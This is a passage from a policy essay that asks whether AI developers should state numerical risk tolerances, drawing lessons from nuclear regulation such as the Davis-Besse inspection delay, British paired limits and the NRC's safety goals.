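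A numerical limit can also hide unfairness. Regulators often treat an average yearly risk of death below one in a million as negligible. Shrader-Frechette objects that children, the elderly and people already exposed to other dangers may face a much higher risk than the average. Many negligible risks can also add up. She borrows a story from the philosopher Jonathan Glover, in which 100 bandits each take one bean from each of 100 villagers' bowls. No bandit noticeably harms any villager, but together they take the villagers' whole lunch.

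When AI developers each add a little to the chance of a catastrophe, those risks add up whether or not anyone states them as numbers. If every developer published the risk it was willing to add, a regulator could at least calculate the total.

### Working towards the target

Koessler and colleagues warn that a company with a numerical limit has a reason to produce a low estimate, and that the calculation can give the result "an added veneer of plausibility". Nuclear companies had this incentive. General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed scram would have excused the company from designing for that accident.

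In a later case, the NRC accepted such a figure. The owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio used a risk assessment to justify delaying an inspection for cracks in the lid of the reactor vessel. The NRC agreed to a delay after judging that it would raise the chance of core damage by about one in 200,000. When workers inspected the lid in 2002, they found that leaking water had eaten through five inches of steel, leaving only a liner three-eighths of an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The NRC later estimated that the chance of core damage while the hole existed had been about six in 1,000, or 1,200 times the increase it had accepted.

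The low estimate made it easier to justify waiting. But the owner also wanted to keep the plant running, and would have had the same motive under a rule that required only that the delay be "safe". Because the NRC had used a number, it could later measure how wrong its judgement had been.

Developers can work towards a capability threshold as well, and a number makes this easier to detect. If Anthropic's threshold for automated research had been "substantial acceleration" instead of a factor of two, METR could not have shown how close the company was to crossing it.

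Koessler and colleagues would reduce the temptation to manipulate the calculation by treating the risk tolerance as one consideration among several. The NRC did much the same when it kept its safety goals out of individual licensing decisions. But a limit that never decides anything is easy to ignore, and the nuclear record does not offer a way to avoid both this problem and the manipulation that a strict limit invites. The most useful protection is probably an outside reviewer with access to the whole calculation.

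### Disputing a level that nobody has stated

A company that sets a capability threshold without estimating the risk has agreed to accept whatever the risk turns out to be. SaferAI argues in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* that every capability threshold contains a hidden tolerance, and that outsiders cannot object to it because there is nothing to "pushback against". This is slightly too strong, because a company that has never estimated the risk has not secretly chosen a figure such as one in 1,000, and nobody could work out a single figure from its safeguards. The AEC also accepted an unknown risk when it licensed reactors believing that a disaster was about a one-in-a-million event. The Reactor Safety Study later put the chance of a core melt 50 times higher.

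SaferAI's practical complaint still holds, because a written tolerance can help people track changes in a policy even when they can't use it to test a plant. When NRC staff loosened their target for failed shutdowns in the 1970s, the Union of Concerned Scientists could say that the target had become ten times weaker, even though nobody could measure whether any reactor met it. Nobody could make such a comparison when Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026.

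A company can still change a written number. It can also keep the number but narrow the list of scenarios it covers, or measure the added risk from a higher baseline. Outsiders need to see the list and the baseline as well as the number.

The other benefit SaferAI claims comes from making estimates. It writes that early nuclear estimates were poor, but that producing them led experts to publish their methods, invite criticism and improve, which eventually made reactors safer. Much of this is true, as the 1975 study's findings about small leaks and the paired valves at Surry show. But SaferAI doesn't mention how slowly this happened. The NRC had not acted on the finding about small leaks when the Three Mile Island accident began with something very similar.

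These discoveries also came from breaking the problem into steps. Asking experts for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe cannot show which safeguard to test. SaferAI's models of cyberattacks are closer to the nuclear work because they estimate each stage separately.

### Who may choose

One respectable reason for companies not to state a risk tolerance is that the choice is not theirs to make. Rasmussen's team took this view in 1975 when it left the question of acceptable risk to society. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate bodies to decide, because the decision requires putting a value on lives and choosing how cautious to be when the evidence is poor.

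Rasmussen's team could leave others to decide how much risk was acceptable because it was not licensing reactors. A company that releases a model has already made that decision, and saying nothing about the level of risk does not return it to the public. Publishing its risk tolerance would show how much risk the company has accepted on other people's behalf, which might make it easier for a government to overrule the company.

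Shrader-Frechette argues that people who understand a danger and are free to refuse it often do, so those who accept it tend to be poor, badly informed or short of alternatives. Neither companies nor regulators can fully solve this problem. Her example is coal miners in Appalachia, who often had to choose between a dangerous job and none. People exposed to an engineered epidemic would not have even that choice. The NRC let critics object by holding public workshops and publishing drafts before it settled on its goals, but it chose the 0.1% figure itself, and the plants' neighbours had no veto.

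### Where reactors are a poor guide

The nuclear comparison is weakest on operating data. Commercial power reactors have about 20,000 reactor-years of experience, and many reactors run for decades on the same design. AI developers replace their models within months. If a model ran for six months without causing a catastrophe, analysts could conclude with 95% confidence only that its average rate is below about six catastrophes a year. Developers can learn more from smaller incidents and near misses, which Koessler and colleagues recommend collecting.

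Even a long record may not be enough to establish how reliable a technology is. Downer (2016) argues in *The Aviation Paradox* that people can know the reliability of airliners in a way that they cannot know the reliability of reactors. Airliners fly so often that investigators have many accidents and faults to study, and manufacturers change their designs cautiously. If reactors are too new and varied for such confidence, AI models are far more so.

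An AI model has no pumps or valves with known failure rates. Its copies are also identical, so they share the same flaws. An analyst who treated a thousand copies as a thousand independent systems would repeat the mistake General Electric made with its control rods.

Deliberate misuse is a larger gap. The NRC left sabotage out of its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. It requires plants to defend against a specified kind of attacker, called the design basis threat, without stating how likely an attack is. That rule resembles a capability threshold more than a risk tolerance. The nuclear record therefore gives no evidence that anyone can usefully estimate the chance of a deliberate attack, the main danger most AI safety frameworks address. A new model may also give attackers abilities not seen in any past attack.

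A government could still set a limit on successful attacks, because the limit applies to the outcome, whatever its cause. To check that limit, analysts would need information that no single organisation has. Koessler and colleagues point out that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and what is vulnerable.

The NRC can also demand evidence and refuse a licence. Nobody has equivalent powers over most AI developers, and METR has had to negotiate for access to information. These powers make a real difference, but a regulator that has them may still rely on companies' data, which can be false. Shrader-Frechette complains that the NRC relied on data from plant owners. Japanese regulators made Tokyo Electric, the owner of the Fukushima plant, temporarily shut 17 reactors because it had falsified inspection records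 over 16 years.

The NRC's health objectives also depend on harm being local. The objective for early deaths limits the average risk for people within a mile of a plant to one in 2 million a year. Koessler and colleagues think an AI tolerance may have to cover the whole world, because a cyberattack can reach any connected system. If a regulator applied the NRC's figure to the world's 8 billion people, it would allow an average of 4,000 deaths a year. A model with a one-in-2-million chance each year of killing everyone would exactly meet that limit. Any AI tolerance copied from the nuclear rules would therefore need a separate limit on very large disasters, which the NRC never adopted.

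### Between one number and none

A company or regulator has options other than a single exact limit or a word such as "low". The statements in this table are illustrative, but each approach has some precedent in nuclear regulation.

| Approach | What a company might publish | Nuclear precedent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Order-of-magnitude bands | We will stop if the yearly risk is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or higher | The interim rule that NRC risk analysts suggested in 1980 |
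| Paired limit and goal | Never above 1 in 1,000 a year, and no further reduction needed below 1 in 100,000 | Britain's figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million |
| Measurable stand-in | Safeguards fail in fewer than 1 in 500 realistic attempts | Core damage frequency (CDF) and large early release frequency (LERF) |
| Stated confidence | We are 90% confident that the yearly risk is below 1 in 10,000 | The NRC's use of the mean, with the uncertainty described |

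Probability bands would be the smallest change from what developers do now. If Anthropic had defined "very low" and "low" as ranges of probability, readers would have known roughly how much its assessment changed in August 2026. Bands also suit weak evidence, because their width shows that the estimate is rough. Tenfold bands may be too narrow. The middle half of the forecasts for a human-caused outbreak would spread over three of them, and a company whose advisers disagreed that much should report all three. But a risk could grow almost tenfold without leaving its band, while a tiny change near a boundary would look important.

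Pairing a limit with a goal makes errors in risk estimates matter less. The British figures are a factor of 100 apart, so an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten cannot move a plant from above the limit to below the goal. If the risk falls between the two, the operator must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues call that duty vague and say it can lead to excessive caution and stifle innovation. For AI developers, it could instead lead to too little caution. The main drawback of an AI safeguard is often delay, and a company racing its competitors may consider almost any delay disproportionate. Someone outside the company would have to judge what was reasonable.

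Developers already use capability thresholds as measurable stand-ins for harm. The NRC had a published calculation connecting its stand-in to a level of harm, which developers mostly lack. NRC staff worked back from the early-death objective to their LERF target, but xAI's limit of one answered question in 20 had no such derivation. Participants in Paris thought it was difficult to translate between risk and capability, and according to the OECD account, this uncertainty has led to diverse ways of setting thresholds. The worked example in the previous section illustrates the difficulty, because changing two of the inputs changed the permitted failure rate a hundredfold. A developer would also have to redo the calculation whenever attackers or society's defences changed.

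Stating how confident one is in a risk estimate is the most direct answer to the charge of false precision, but it can mislead. Downer and Ramana imagine experts who are 99.9999999% certain that a reactor will not fail but only 80% certain that this number is correct. They call such a statement almost nonsensical, because the first number should already account for the doubt. More modest claims have the same problem. Suppose a company is 90% confident that the yearly risk is one in 10,000 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is one in 100. The average risk is then about one in 900, 11 times the figure the company would probably quote. A company that states its confidence should therefore publish the average as well.

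The best approach may differ from one danger to another. Participants in Paris warned against applying the same standard to every danger, because there is a long record of cybercrime but not of the risks from autonomous AI. For cyberattacks, a developer could publish a limit in dollars and an estimate with its range. For loss of control, it could state a tolerance and admit that it cannot yet show the tolerance is met. AEC staff were in that position with their one-in-a-million figure in 1973, while the agency was still telling the public that the worst accidents were not credible.
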